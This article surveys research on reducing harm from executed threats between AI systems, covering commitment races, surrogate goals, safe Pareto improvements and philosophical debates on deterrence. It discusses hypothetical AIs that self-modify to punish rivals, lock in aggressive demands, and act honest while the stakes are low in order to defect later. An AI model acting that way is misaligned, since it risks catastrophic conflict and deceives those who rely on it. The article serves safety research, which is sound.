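# Reducing the harm from threats that are carried out in conflicts between AI systems

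## Threats, demands and what happens when a threat fails

In bargaining, a threat is an announcement by one party, the threatener, that it will harm another, the target, unless the target meets a demand. The threatener normally wants the concession and has no independent interest in the harm, which tends to leave it worse off too. If the threat works, the threatener doesn't have to carry it out. Sometimes the target refuses and the threatener goes ahead. This is called an executed threat, and it leaves both parties worse off with the demand still unmet.

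Thomas Schelling and other Cold War strategists studied threats between people and between states. In a smaller and much newer literature, researchers study what happens when the parties are AI systems, or people who have handed their decisions to AI systems, and how to make failed threats less destructive. They are motivated partly by the fear that conflict between very powerful systems could cause suffering on a far larger scale than any so far, which they call an s-risk.

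In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice announces that she will spend $100 on negative ads about Bob's business unless he retreats from the local market. Bob's retreat is the demand, and the ads are the announced harm. This is a default threat because the ads would damage something Bob cares about in its own right. If Bob refuses, Alice may waste her money only to make things worse for him.

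To see why she might or might not do it, suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and be worth $200 to Alice, and that the ads would cost Bob $400 in lost sales.

| What happens | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat, or drops it | 0 | 0 |
| Bob leaves the market | +$200 | −$300 |
| Bob refuses and Alice runs the ads | −$100 | −$400 |

Once Bob has refused, running the ads would cost Alice $100 and gain her nothing. If Bob expects her to back down at that point, he will ignore the threat. Alice therefore needs a credible commitment, which is a way of binding her future actions that Bob has good reason to believe will hold. For instance, she could sign a contract under which she forfeits $150 if Bob stays and she doesn't run the ads. Backing down would then cost her more than running them. If Bob has read the contract, he expects to lose $400 by staying and $300 by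 leaving, so he leaves.

But he may not have read it, may doubt that anyone would enforce it, or may have signed a contract of his own that penalises him for leaving. Then the parties end up in the bottom row, which here is the disagreement outcome, meaning what each party gets if bargaining fails.

Alice and Bob are both better off in either of the top two rows than in the bottom row. Moving from the bottom row to either of those rows is therefore a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves no party in the bargain worse off and at least one better off. (Game theorists often call this a strict Pareto improvement and use "Pareto improvement" to include changes that make no difference to anyone.) Moving from the top row to the middle row is not a Pareto improvement, because Alice gains but Bob loses. They can agree that the ads were a waste even if they never agree about whether Bob should leave.

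### The game of Chicken

The standard model of such a standoff is Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and each must either dare (drive on) or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give it these payoffs, with Player 1's first in each cell:

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
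| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

A driver who dares demands the road and accepts a crash if the other driver does not yield. The threat is carried out in the top left cell, where both dare and each gets −9. Alice and Bob's situation roughly fits the table. Alice dares by committing to the ads, Bob dares by committing to stay, and the ads run only if both commit.

In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. Chicken has two obvious equilibria, in each of which one player dares and the other swerves, and each player prefers the one in which it dares. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. If the other player dares with probability p, daring yields 5 − 14p on average and swerving yields 3 − 2p, and the two are equal at p = 1/6. When both dare one time in six, they crash one time in 36, and each averages about 2.67, a little less than the 3 each would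 get if both swerved. Players can therefore crash even when their beliefs about each other's odds of daring are entirely correct.

Players with wrong beliefs can do far worse. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out, each might expect its own favourite equilibrium. Both then dare, each confident that the other will swerve, and they are certain to crash. Agreeing to toss a coin for who swerves would be worth 3 to each player on average, but a player who expects to get 5 without the agreement has no reason to sign it. Asking the players what they expect would not help much either, since anyone hoping for the better side of a deal has a reason to claim that they were going to dare.

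A driver in a game of chicken can try to win by committing not to swerve. *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case risks from advanced AI, gives the classic example of visibly throwing one's steering wheel out of the window. This works well if the opponent sees it in time and can still swerve. The danger in a commitment race is that both drivers may throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, because each gains by being first.

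### Four factors in the expected harm

How much harm should one expect from executed threats? The quantity breaks down into four factors:

expected harm = (chance that someone makes a threat) × (chance that the target refuses it) × (chance that the threatener then executes it) × (loss if it does)

In the advertising case, suppose there is a 50% chance that Alice makes the threat, a 20% chance that Bob refuses if she does, and a 50% chance that she runs the ads if he refuses. The ads cost the two of them $500 together. The expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × $500 = $25, of which Bob bears $20.

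Most familiar defences make threats less likely to be made or carried out. Laws against extortion make threats rarer, and *Research priorities for preventing threats*, a list of open questions, suggests that illegality is plausibly the main thing that prevents extortion today. It also includes the question of how to stop advanced AI systems from committing themselves to carrying out threats, which would lower the chance that a refusal leads to harm.

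A policy of never giving in is riskier, because it makes Alice less likely to threaten but Bob more likely to refuse. If Bob adopts one, his chance of refusing rises from 20% to 100%, so the policy reduces the expected harm from executed threats only if Alice's chance of threatening falls from 50% to below 10%. If it falls to 5%, the expected harm halves to $12.50. If it falls only to 20%, the expected harm doubles to $50. A threatener who could predict Bob perfectly would never threaten him, knowing he would refuse. Whether the policy reduces harm therefore depends on how far real threateners fall short of perfect prediction.

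Another option is to reduce the loss without changing the three probabilities. Suppose Bob employs an AI agent that cares as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on ads against him. This added goal is called a surrogate goal. Alice can now threaten to burn her money instead of buying ads. If she does, and the agent refuses as often as before, carrying out the threat costs Alice $100 and Bob nothing. The expected harm falls from $25 to $5, and Bob's share of it falls from $20 to zero.

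That arithmetic assumes that making failed threats less harmful does not make them more common. In this example, the overall chance of an executed threat is 5%, and it would have to rise above 25% to cancel out the reduction in harm. The most serious question about any measure of this type is whether people and AI systems would threaten more, or refuse demands more often, once less was at stake.

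The formula also leaves out what the target loses by giving in. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* states that surrogate goals address only the outcome in which the threatener carries out the threat, and that the target may still hand over resources. In the advertising case, giving in is the much larger problem. Bob gives in 40% of the time, at an expected cost of $120, compared with $20 from executed ads.

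The case for focusing on the loss from executed threats rests on conflicts where the threatened harm is much larger than what is demanded. If there is no limit to the harm a threatener can threaten, even rare refusals can account for most of the expected loss. For example, if Bob were threatened with something that would cost him $1 million instead of with the ads, he would surely refuse less often. But even if he refused only one such threat in a thousand, his expected loss from execution would be $250, compared with about $150 from concessions.

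### Why AI agents change the picture

People and governments can bind themselves only imperfectly, because they renegotiate contracts, replace leaders and lose their nerve. Advanced AI systems may have better tools for doing so.

An AI may have the power to bind its successor. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, mentions AIs that deploy subagents under auditable instructions, and describes how this could go wrong. Suppose two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before seeing that the other has too. Their demands are then incompatible, because they add up to 120% of the resource. No agreement can meet both, so the parties get the disagreement outcome, however bad that is.

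AI systems may also be able to show each other the code or decision procedure they will follow. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), two AIs bargain by reporting what they demand and what they will do if bargaining fails, and each follows a program that can respond to the other's program. One example program demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually accept. Otherwise, it insists on at least half and fights if the two disagree. A human negotiator can state the same policy, but an AI's counterpart could inspect the program to check whether the statement is true.

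The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency might make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive, but might also let agents verify each other's cooperative commitments. For example, an agent could promise to cooperate if its counterpart runs the same program, and each could inspect the other's program rather than rely on its word.

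*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament delegates the decision to a commission of experts, under public and binding instructions. If both commissions send the army, the countries fight a war and each gets −3. If only one does, its country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1. This is Chicken again, with war in place of the crash. Delegating to better strategists does not remove the danger, because even brilliant ones may fail to settle on the same equilibrium.

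Delegation does let people choose what the delegate wants. Baumann thinks it may be hard for people to acquire a new goal on purpose, whereas designers could give an AI system a surrogate goal from the start. The goal would still have to be credible, because Alice will burn money only if she trusts that Bob's agent really minds.

Much of this is conjecture about systems that do not yet exist. DiGiovanni's model assumes that every commitment is fully credible, neither side has private information, and only two agents interact at a time. He expects the assumptions about credibility and private information to fail in real bargaining, but doubts that this would change which remedies look most promising. Nobody has yet been able to test that judgement on such systems.

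### Where the idea came from

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld first proposed redirecting threats toward something harmless in unpublished work at the Center in 2016. Tobias Baumann published the first post about the idea in 2017 and coined the term "surrogate goals", crediting Oesterheld with raising the idea in conversation. The Center republished the post on its blog in February 2018. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, independently came to a similar idea but, by Baumann's account, concluded that it would not work.

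Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later worked out the mathematics. They presented a short version of their paper at a conference on multi-agent systems in 2021 and published the full version in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* in October 2022. The paper introduced the more general notion of a safe Pareto improvement, which is any change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

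On 20 April 2026 DiGiovanni posted the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. It shifts some attention from inventing these arrangements to keeping them available, since early AI systems, or the people supervising them, might make hasty commitments that rule out such arrangements. By December 2026 this agenda was one of two that took up most of the Center's work, and the Center had published plans to continue it in 2027.

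## Commitment races and other causes of executed threats

An executed threat leaves both parties worse off than a deal they could have made instead, and often both could see this beforehand. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) argues that AI systems won't necessarily find such a deal, however intelligent they are, because an agent can make the best choice given what it knows and still help bring about an outcome that everyone regrets. With the payoffs given earlier for Chicken, a driver who thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will dare expects 3.6 from daring and 2.8 from swerving. Daring is therefore the better choice for that driver, but if both drivers reason this way, they crash.

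DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict for the most part, but he disputes the reasons people give for being confident of this.

### The commitment races argument

*The Commitment Races problem* (2019), by the AI risk researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gives the best-known account of how capable agents could get into this position. His argument concerns "consequentialists", a term he uses more narrowly than philosophers usually do. He means agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how they came to face their options. Faced with a credible threat, such an agent gives in if it expects refusing to turn out worse, even though the threatener created the whole problem.

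Kokotajlo infers that consequentialists are bullies, because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and also cowards, because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up. They therefore give in to credible threats unless they expect this to invite many more threats.

Agents like these benefit from committing first, as players do in Chicken. A target can do this too, since an agent that has already committed to refusing is not worth threatening. Kokotajlo adds that committing "first" means committing before learning what the other agent has done, rather than earlier in time, because an agent can adapt only to commitments it knows about. Both agents can therefore be first, and their commitments may then clash.

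The next premise is that earlier commitments tend to be worse. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. Both do well if they keep passing, but each wants to take the larger share just before the other does. Similarly, the agents would all gain if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. They may therefore commit before learning things that would have changed their minds.

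In his main example, two AIs think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds the demander's share under the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement outcome. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the efficient division that gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Many years later they meet and become locked into all-out war.

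The two definitions often agree, but not always. Suppose the AIs must divide 100 units of computing hardware and neither gets any without a deal. A can use all 100 units and B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, since 50 × 50 is more than, say, 60 × 40. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each AI two-thirds of the most it could use, which is about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard and B to the Nash standard, they demand 67 and 50, a total of 117, and each classes the other as a bully. If the standards were swapped, A would ask for 50 and B for 33, and there would be no fight. The AIs could not know which case would arise, because they made their commitments years before they met.

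Neither AI in this story set out to exploit anyone. Both adopted a defence against exploitation, and the defences collided.

Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent AI might commit rashly, because the pressure to influence others pushes agents to commit sooner than they otherwise would, possibly before they are wise enough to choose well. He also considers the suggestion that any AI persuaded by "commit now, before the others do" would be persuaded by so many other bad arguments for haste that it would be harmless. He hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it.

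Another objection is that costly fights over threats are fairly rare among people. Part of Kokotajlo's reply is that people find it hard to bind themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't have gone through with it. An AI, however, might only need to alter its code to bind itself. Kokotajlo does not say that disastrous commitments are the default outcome, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on preventing them.

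### Two AIs that each demand 60%

In DiGiovanni's example, which has the same structure but no disagreement about fairness, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Suppose the resource is worth 100. If neither AI locks in a demand, they split it equally. If only one does, the other sees this and settles for 40. If both do, they fight, and each gets 10.

| | B locks in 60 | B waits |
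|---|---|---|
| **A locks in 60** | 10, 10 | 60, 40 |
| **A waits** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

Suppose that verification takes a day, so each AI must choose before it can see whether the other has locked in. If A thinks B will lock in with probability p, locking in is worth 60 − 50p to A and waiting is worth 50 − 10p, so A expects more from locking in if p is below 1/4. If each AI puts the chance at 20%, each expects 50 from locking in and 48 from waiting. Both therefore lock in and get 10 each, a combined 80 less than if both had waited, although each expected to gain only 2 by locking in. Each estimate may have been reasonable given the evidence.

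Faster verification would help, because if it took a minute instead of a day, the slower AI would usually see the other's commitment in time and accept 40. But AIs are also more tempted to make commitments that are easier to verify.

### Why backing down doesn't simply solve it

One remedy is a conditional commitment, in which A demands 60 but backs down and takes 40 if B has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni points out that A may decline to do this for fear that B will exploit it. If B knows about the condition, B can commit unconditionally to demanding 60 without risking a fight.

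Suppose that two AIs with the clause would notice the clash and settle for 50 each. Then the choice between including the clause and leaving it out has the same payoffs as the table above, with "leaves out the clause" in place of "locks in 60" and "includes it" in place of "waits". A does best to include the clause if B has left it out, and to leave it out if B has included it, so the AIs are again playing Chicken, this time over which of them has to include the clause.

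*Taboo “equilibrium”* (DiGiovanni, 2026) applies the same reasoning to an AI that reads its counterpart's program before it commits. Bob could read Alice's program on a trusted server and then choose demands that fit hers. But Alice might have added an instruction to demand more if Bob reads her program first, reasoning that anyone who does so is probably preparing to accommodate her. Bob then has to choose between reading the program, which avoids a fight but may get him a worse deal, and committing without reading it. He may prefer the second option if he thinks Alice will probably be reasonable, or if he doesn't mind a fight very much.

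He and Alice might still coordinate if they reasoned in the same way. Each could then treat its own choice as strong evidence of the other's and choose the fair demand. DiGiovanni doubts this would be reliable. Two AIs could accept the same theory of rational choice and still model the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. The Center on Long-Term Risk observes that even arbitrarily capable agents might start from different prior beliefs. There may be no single rational way to act that they would converge on.

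DiGiovanni explains only why the ability to make conditional commitments does not guarantee compatible demands. He acknowledges that this does not show that clashes are inevitable or that it is rational to risk one.

The losses also need not be total. A reader of DiGiovanni's bargaining model suggested commitments that would destroy only part of the resource when demands overlap. Suppose each side demands 51% and commits to destroying whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half a point for every point its own share falls below 51%. If they start with 50% each, each punishment triggers further punishment until both have 47%. Together they lose 6% of the resource instead of fighting over all of it. Larger demands lead to much larger losses. If both sides demanded 60% under the same kind of rule, each would end up with 20%.

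### A model of AI bargaining without equilibrium

Most of the important decisions in these examples come before bargaining starts. DiGiovanni's 2026 model therefore divides the interaction at time T, the first moment when both agents know which single program the other has committed to.

After T, the programs bargain. If they commit to incompatible demands, each agent does what it said it would, which might be anything from leaving the resource alone to starting a conflict.

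Before T, an agent has much more freedom. It can commit to a single program straight away, or make a partial commitment, which restricts the programs it may later choose without settling on one. For example, it could hand its future decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, or its developers could write a norm of impartial bargaining into a specification that outsiders can audit. Partial commitments make the dilemma in Kokotajlo's argument less severe, because an agent can bind itself early on the points it is sure of and keep thinking about the rest. The agent can also use the time before T to work through possible strategies or develop better ways to make its commitments verifiable.

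An agent can also open or close information channels, such as a server through which it learns what the other agent has committed to. Closing one can discourage the other agent from committing to an aggressive demand. Suppose Alice wants to adopt a sophisticated program but cannot yet commit to it credibly. Bob might meanwhile commit to a very high demand, but only if he expects her to find out and adjust. If Alice can show him that she won't see any such commitment until she is ready to make her own, he has less reason to make it. However, Bob may do the same to her, and then both must choose their programs without knowing what the other has chosen.

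DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium. Agents who choose separately will generally reach one only if they predict each other correctly. He thinks correct prediction is a strong assumption when there are so many possible conditional commitments, particularly when agents may gain by not learning about each other before they commit.

AIs might learn to predict each other from experience, since in some formal results players who interact repeatedly learn to play an equilibrium. DiGiovanni objects that an AI's past dealings may have had much lower stakes, and that the other AI has presumably changed its views of its rivals since then. It is unclear how to extrapolate from such a record to a single decisive negotiation. He also does not expect all rational agents to predict each other by introspection. He finds it more plausible that there are several clusters of similar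 agents, and that agents predict each other accurately only within a cluster.

He proposes instead to ask what beliefs AIs would plausibly have about each other and what they would do given those beliefs. This fits the 60% case well, where the outcome depended on whether each AI put the other's chance of locking in above or below 25%. The model therefore gives no estimate of how often demands would clash, since that would require knowing the beliefs of systems nobody has built.

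### Causes known from the study of war

Political scientists have long faced a similar puzzle about why states fight wars even though wars are costly. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that most of the standard explanations are inadequate because they don't explain why the two sides failed to find a settlement or couldn't rely on one. Even if both sides expected to gain from fighting, a settlement could have given each of them more.

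Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* sets out a simple version of the bargaining model that grew from this work. Suppose that A and B each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over. War is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the total to each, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives A between 40% and 60%.

Fearon's first explanation is private information. Suppose that A has a secret weapon and puts its chance of winning at 80%, while B, who doesn't know about the weapon, thinks the odds are even. A won't accept less than 64% and B won't accept less than 40%, so no division satisfies both. A could tell B about the weapon, but B knows that A would have a reason to say this even if it were false, so the claim is hard to believe. In Fearon's account, private information leads to war only when the parties also have a reason to lie about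 it. Otherwise they could tell each other what they know.

Goldstein expects this problem to be severe between AIs and humans because AI capabilities are hard to measure, there is no obvious way to turn a benchmark score into a chance of victory, no such war has ever happened, and humans and AIs would probably analyse the same data differently. Some of these reasons also apply to conflicts between AI systems, particularly the lack of past wars, but others may not, such as the difference in analysis.

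Transparency is the natural remedy. If A could prove what weapon it has without making the weapon useless, B would revise its estimate and they could settle. Greater intelligence is less certain to help, because it could improve both sides' bluffs as well as their estimates.

Fearon's second explanation is that the parties may be unable to commit to a deal they would both prefer. The clearest case is a shift in power. Suppose A and B are evenly matched today, but B's chance of winning will soon fall to 10%. What they are dividing today is worth 100, and what they will divide later is worth 1,000. A war now would settle both, again destroying 20%, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 1,100 = 440 to B. If B keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 now. Later, A will need to offer it only 80, since that is all B could then expect from fighting. B therefore prefers attacking now to a peace worth at most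 180. Both would do better by splitting everything equally, for 550 each, but B has no reason to believe that A will keep such a deal once A is strong.

Fearon's commitment problem is a cause of war that arises because parties cannot bind their future conduct. An AI that could bind itself would remove this cause entirely, but the same ability would also let it enter a commitment race. Better commitment technology therefore helps or hurts depending on what agents use it for.

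*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, by a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives some reason to expect that the ability to make credible commitments will help more than it harms. Many ways of proving one's intentions need the other party's cooperation, such as paying for a capable third party to inspect both systems. A trading partner has good reason to cooperate, but the target of a threat would rather not learn of it. Similarly, a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. Simple automatic devices are an exception, because they may be too crude for a complicated trade agreement but are well suited to destruction. An AI could also commit itself to a threat without waiting for the target to verify it, although that would usually be unwise.

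Fearon allows for a third explanation, that the parties might be fighting over something they can't divide. He finds it less convincing because they could usually compensate the loser in some other way, take turns or draw lots.

Transparency and intelligence help more in a Prisoner's Dilemma than in Chicken. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Two AIs that can read each other's programs can solve this by promising to cooperate with any copy of their own program. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* stresses that this works because they agree on the outcome they are trying to reach. In Chicken they disagree about which outcome to reach, and greater capability may not settle the disagreement. Similarly, a stronger Go player finds it easier to beat a given opponent but no easier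 to beat a copy of itself. As AIs become more capable, they may get better both at coordinating and at securing the larger share.

### Reputation

People who deal with each other repeatedly have further reasons for restraint. Kokotajlo accepts that reputation usually prevents the worst outcomes when the stakes are low. For example, even a consequentialist child won't hand over lunch money if doing so will bring the bully back every day. Kokotajlo is less sure that reputation would restrain powerful AIs, because some may be hard to retaliate against and some may not expect to meet others who would exploit a show of weakness. Even in repeated games, an agent that commits early may be able to impose the outcome it prefers, since game theorists have shown that these games can have many equilibria, including ones that favor one side.

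*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that an agent that plans far ahead will want to appear honest while the stakes are low, whatever it intends to do once they rise. In a contest that could eliminate some of the players, the largest conflicts may also leave the fewest future dealings in which an honest reputation would matter.

A commenter on that post replied that this partly corrects itself. If honesty in small matters were poor evidence of honesty in large ones, fewer agents would bother to fake it, and it would become better evidence again. Early dealings might also let the parties break up large decisions into many small ones, so that they always have future dealings to protect. The second suggestion seems more useful because designers of agreements could act on it, though it does little for two AIs that meet for the first time with everything at stake.

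DiGiovanni's 2026 model covers only two agents at a time, so it omits the effects of reputation. Reputation is one of the main restraints on threats in a world where many AIs watch each other's conduct, but it may also give an agent a reason to carry out a threat, to become known for following through.

### Updateless decision theories

Some researchers hope that a better theory of rational choice would end commitment races. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. If an earlier version of itself would have wanted to commit to refusing a certain demand, the agent refuses it, even if it never made that commitment. It therefore has no need to commit early, and can think for as long as it likes before doing what a wiser version of its past self would have wanted.

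*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* grants that updatelessness could prevent one kind of mistake. If an AI would have committed to the Nash solution only because it had never heard of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, an updateless AI could take the alternative into account when it came up. But two updateless agents may each refuse to let their demands depend on what they learn of the other's demands, because such dependence would weaken their position. They are then effectively playing Chicken without seeing each other. Each will dare if its prior beliefs assign a high enough probability to the other swerving, and nothing ensures that their priors match.

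Updateless agents can learn anything about each other, but they must decide in advance which facts to act on. An agent that acts on more of what it learns can avoid more fights but is also easier to exploit. How much it should act on depends on which agents it expects to meet.

Kokotajlo thinks updatelessness may even make the race worse, since becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. Agents that see the advantage in this have an incentive to do it early, before they have thought hard about it.

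Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, wrote in a later exchange with Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky that he had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that others seemed to have got stuck at about the same point. Yudkowsky had described how he would act in one particular game, but Dai did not know how to turn this into a general theory. Dai thought it possible that no clean solution exists, and that agents would try to outdo each other at making good commitments quickly, with some trade and cooperation. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he didn't know how to resolve.

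### Learned defences against exploitation

Kokotajlo has since become more hopeful, and he now doubts his original premise that AIs will start out as pure consequentialists. Training, like evolution, will probably give them habits and norms that protect them from exploitation, such as a sense of fairness or a refusal to reward bullies. Threatening such agents wastes resources and starts fights, so an agent that expects to meet many of them has less reason to race to commit. An agent that understands commitment races also has a reason to stop being a consequentialist, because consequentialists attract threats. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to handle these conflicts better than people do, although he still counts the problem among his top priorities.

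This is a good reason to doubt that the pure race describes real systems, but a weaker reason to expect peace. Kokotajlo notes that most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries. But he attributes this to governments suppressing kidnapping, and the targets' own defences have little to do with it. The most powerful AIs may have no government above them to suppress threats in the same way.

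Defences against exploitation can also lead to conflict. A refusal to give in protects an agent from being exploited, but not from being harmed by a threatener that committed itself before learning of the refusal. The two AIs that went to war over the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both had such defences. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* similarly argues that the advice to demand a fair share and reject unfair offers in proportion to how unfair they are solves the problem only if nearly everyone follows it and they agree closely enough on what is fair.

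Kokotajlo's other suggestion is to delay choosing a bargaining strategy. Designers could have an AI avoid thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until it has studied commitment races and found a strategy with good properties, rather than building a strategy into it. This should reduce the number of hasty commitments, but the AI would still be vulnerable to any rival that made a commitment in the meantime.

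## Whether to carry out a threat that has failed

The simplest way to prevent the harm from a failed threat is not to carry it out. But Bob would ignore Alice's threat if he knew she would relent, so she can make effective threats only if she would waste $100 on useless ads when one fails.

Philosophers argued about this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly with nuclear weapons in mind. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, sets out the puzzle roughly as follows:

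1. The best way to stop someone from doing harm may be to threaten retaliation.
2. A bluff may not work, so the threatener may have to really intend to retaliate.
3. Forming that intention therefore seems right.
4. If the threat fails anyway, retaliating may only add useless harm.
5. Retaliating therefore seems wrong, even though it seemed right to intend it.

Lewis was writing about threats meant to prevent an attack. Alice's threat is extortion, which is much harder to justify, but once it has failed she faces the same choice of whether to carry it out.

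### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that probably can't prevent a nuclear attack unless it intends to retaliate. This intention would very likely prevent the attack, and retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less. But if the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because doing so would kill millions of innocent people.

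Kavka argues that in such a case it is right to intend something that it would be wrong to do. We normally judge an intention by the act it leads to, but an intention to retaliate also affects what the other side does, and if it deters them, the retaliation never happens.

He then argues that a rational and morally good agent couldn't form this intention, because it knows it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate once the threat had failed, and it can't sincerely intend to act against reasons it accepts. It may therefore be right for a good agent to corrupt itself, for instance through a re-education program that it expects to make it vengeful. Likewise, it may be wrong for an agent that is already vengeful to reform. If Kavka is right, training an AI system out of a disposition to retaliate might expose its users to attacks that the disposition had been deterring.

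Kavka expects few real cases to meet his conditions, because a defender can usually bluff. Such cases might be more common among AI systems that can read each other's programs, since bluffing would be harder.

### Gauthier's defence of retaliation

David Gauthier argued in 1984 that carrying out a failed threat could be rational. According to MacIntosh's reconstruction in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), Gauthier thought an agent should adopt whichever dispositions it expects to serve it best and then act on them. On this view, if a disposition to retaliate was the best one to have, retaliating is rational even though it achieves nothing, provided the agent had considered that the threat might fail. An agent that accepts this can deter attackers who would ignore one that decides case by case whether to retaliate.

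Gauthier also objected that nobody can consistently accept a deterrent policy while rejecting the actions it requires. Lewis replies that this is consistent because forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. He grants that the right act might then cause the wrong one.

Another philosopher, Mark Vorobej, accepted Gauthier's standard for the sake of argument and used it to argue against him. A disposition to retaliate serves the agent best before an attack, but a disposition not to retaliate would serve it better afterward. An agent that chooses dispositions by their usefulness should therefore change once it is attacked. Since the agent can foresee this, it can't rationally intend to retaliate in the first place.

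Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, describes two people on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. One always carries out his threats, and hopes to enslave the other by threatening to explode a bomb. His victim escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats. One day the bomber forgets this and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The victim ignores him, and they both die. Parfit allows that the victim may have had good reason to acquire the disposition, but denies that this made acting on it rational.

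In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier partly changed his mind after comparing threats with assurances. Suppose two farmers would both gain if they helped each other harvest, and one needs help a week before the other. If the first farmer can sincerely promise to return the favour, he gets the help, and even after returning it he is better off than if he had worked alone. By contrast, if Alice runs the ads after Bob refuses, she is worse off than if she had never threatened him. Gauthier concluded that it is normally irrational to carry out a single failed threat, and that a rational agent who knows this can't sincerely make such a threat.

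Gauthier still defended policies of making and enforcing threats. Suppose Alice threatens ten businesses on the same terms, and eight leave while two refuse. She gains $1,600 and spends $200 on ads against the two that refused. She does better than she would without the policy, so running the ads is rational by Gauthier's revised standard.

Gauthier made an exception for what he called apocalyptic threats, which would harm the threatener more if carried out than the whole policy could benefit it. If the ads cost Alice $5,000, a single refusal would lose her more than she could gain from the other nine businesses. Because the exception depends on the harm to the threatener, it doesn't protect against a threat that would be catastrophic for the target but do the threatener little harm.

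Gauthier also suggested that threats might be pointless among fully rational people, since their best policy might be to resist threats. Harm could still occur if one party misjudged the other.

### Programs that cannot reconsider

Lewis's and Vorobej's replies both concern an agent who chooses twice, once before the threat fails and once after. If a program that cannot reconsider carries out the threat, nobody makes the second choice. Kavka mentions that a defender can make a threat more believable by having a machine retaliate automatically. MacIntosh compares an irrevocable disposition to a dead man's switch, which goes off when its holder lets go. There may be good reasons to build such a device even if what it later does is pointless.

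The philosophers' disagreement therefore matters less for an AI agent that has bound itself completely. Someone who agrees with Lewis and someone who agrees with the early Gauthier could both approve of launching the program. By the time the target refuses, it is too late to advise the agent to relent, so anyone who wants to reduce the harm has to influence the program's behavior before launch.

Such a program also can't use what its owner learns later. Lewis points out that after a nuclear attack, a commander would know very little about what had survived or what might still protect the country. The commander would face a terrible choice but could at least look at the evidence. An automatic system would follow instructions written before that evidence existed. Similarly, a program that runs Alice's ads whenever Bob stays would run them even if her message had never reached him.

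Alice could add exceptions, but Bob might exploit them. If the program doesn't carry out a threat that Bob never received, he has a reason to stop reading his messages.

Some AI agents will be able to reconsider but will choose not to. Updateless agents, which stick to the policy they would have chosen in advance, do roughly what Gauthier recommended in 1984. Persuading such an agent that running the ads is now useless wouldn't change its behaviour, because it had already allowed for that possibility when it evaluated the policy.

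### Refusing an unfair split

Turning down a bad deal can raise the same problem. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide $10 and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Refusing an offer of $1 leaves the responder $1 worse off, but a proposer who knows the responder will accept $1 has no reason to offer more.

The damage is limited here because the responder only withholds its cooperation, which leaves neither player worse off than if they had never met. But Alice's ads would leave Bob worse off than that, and a threatener may be able to do almost unlimited harm.

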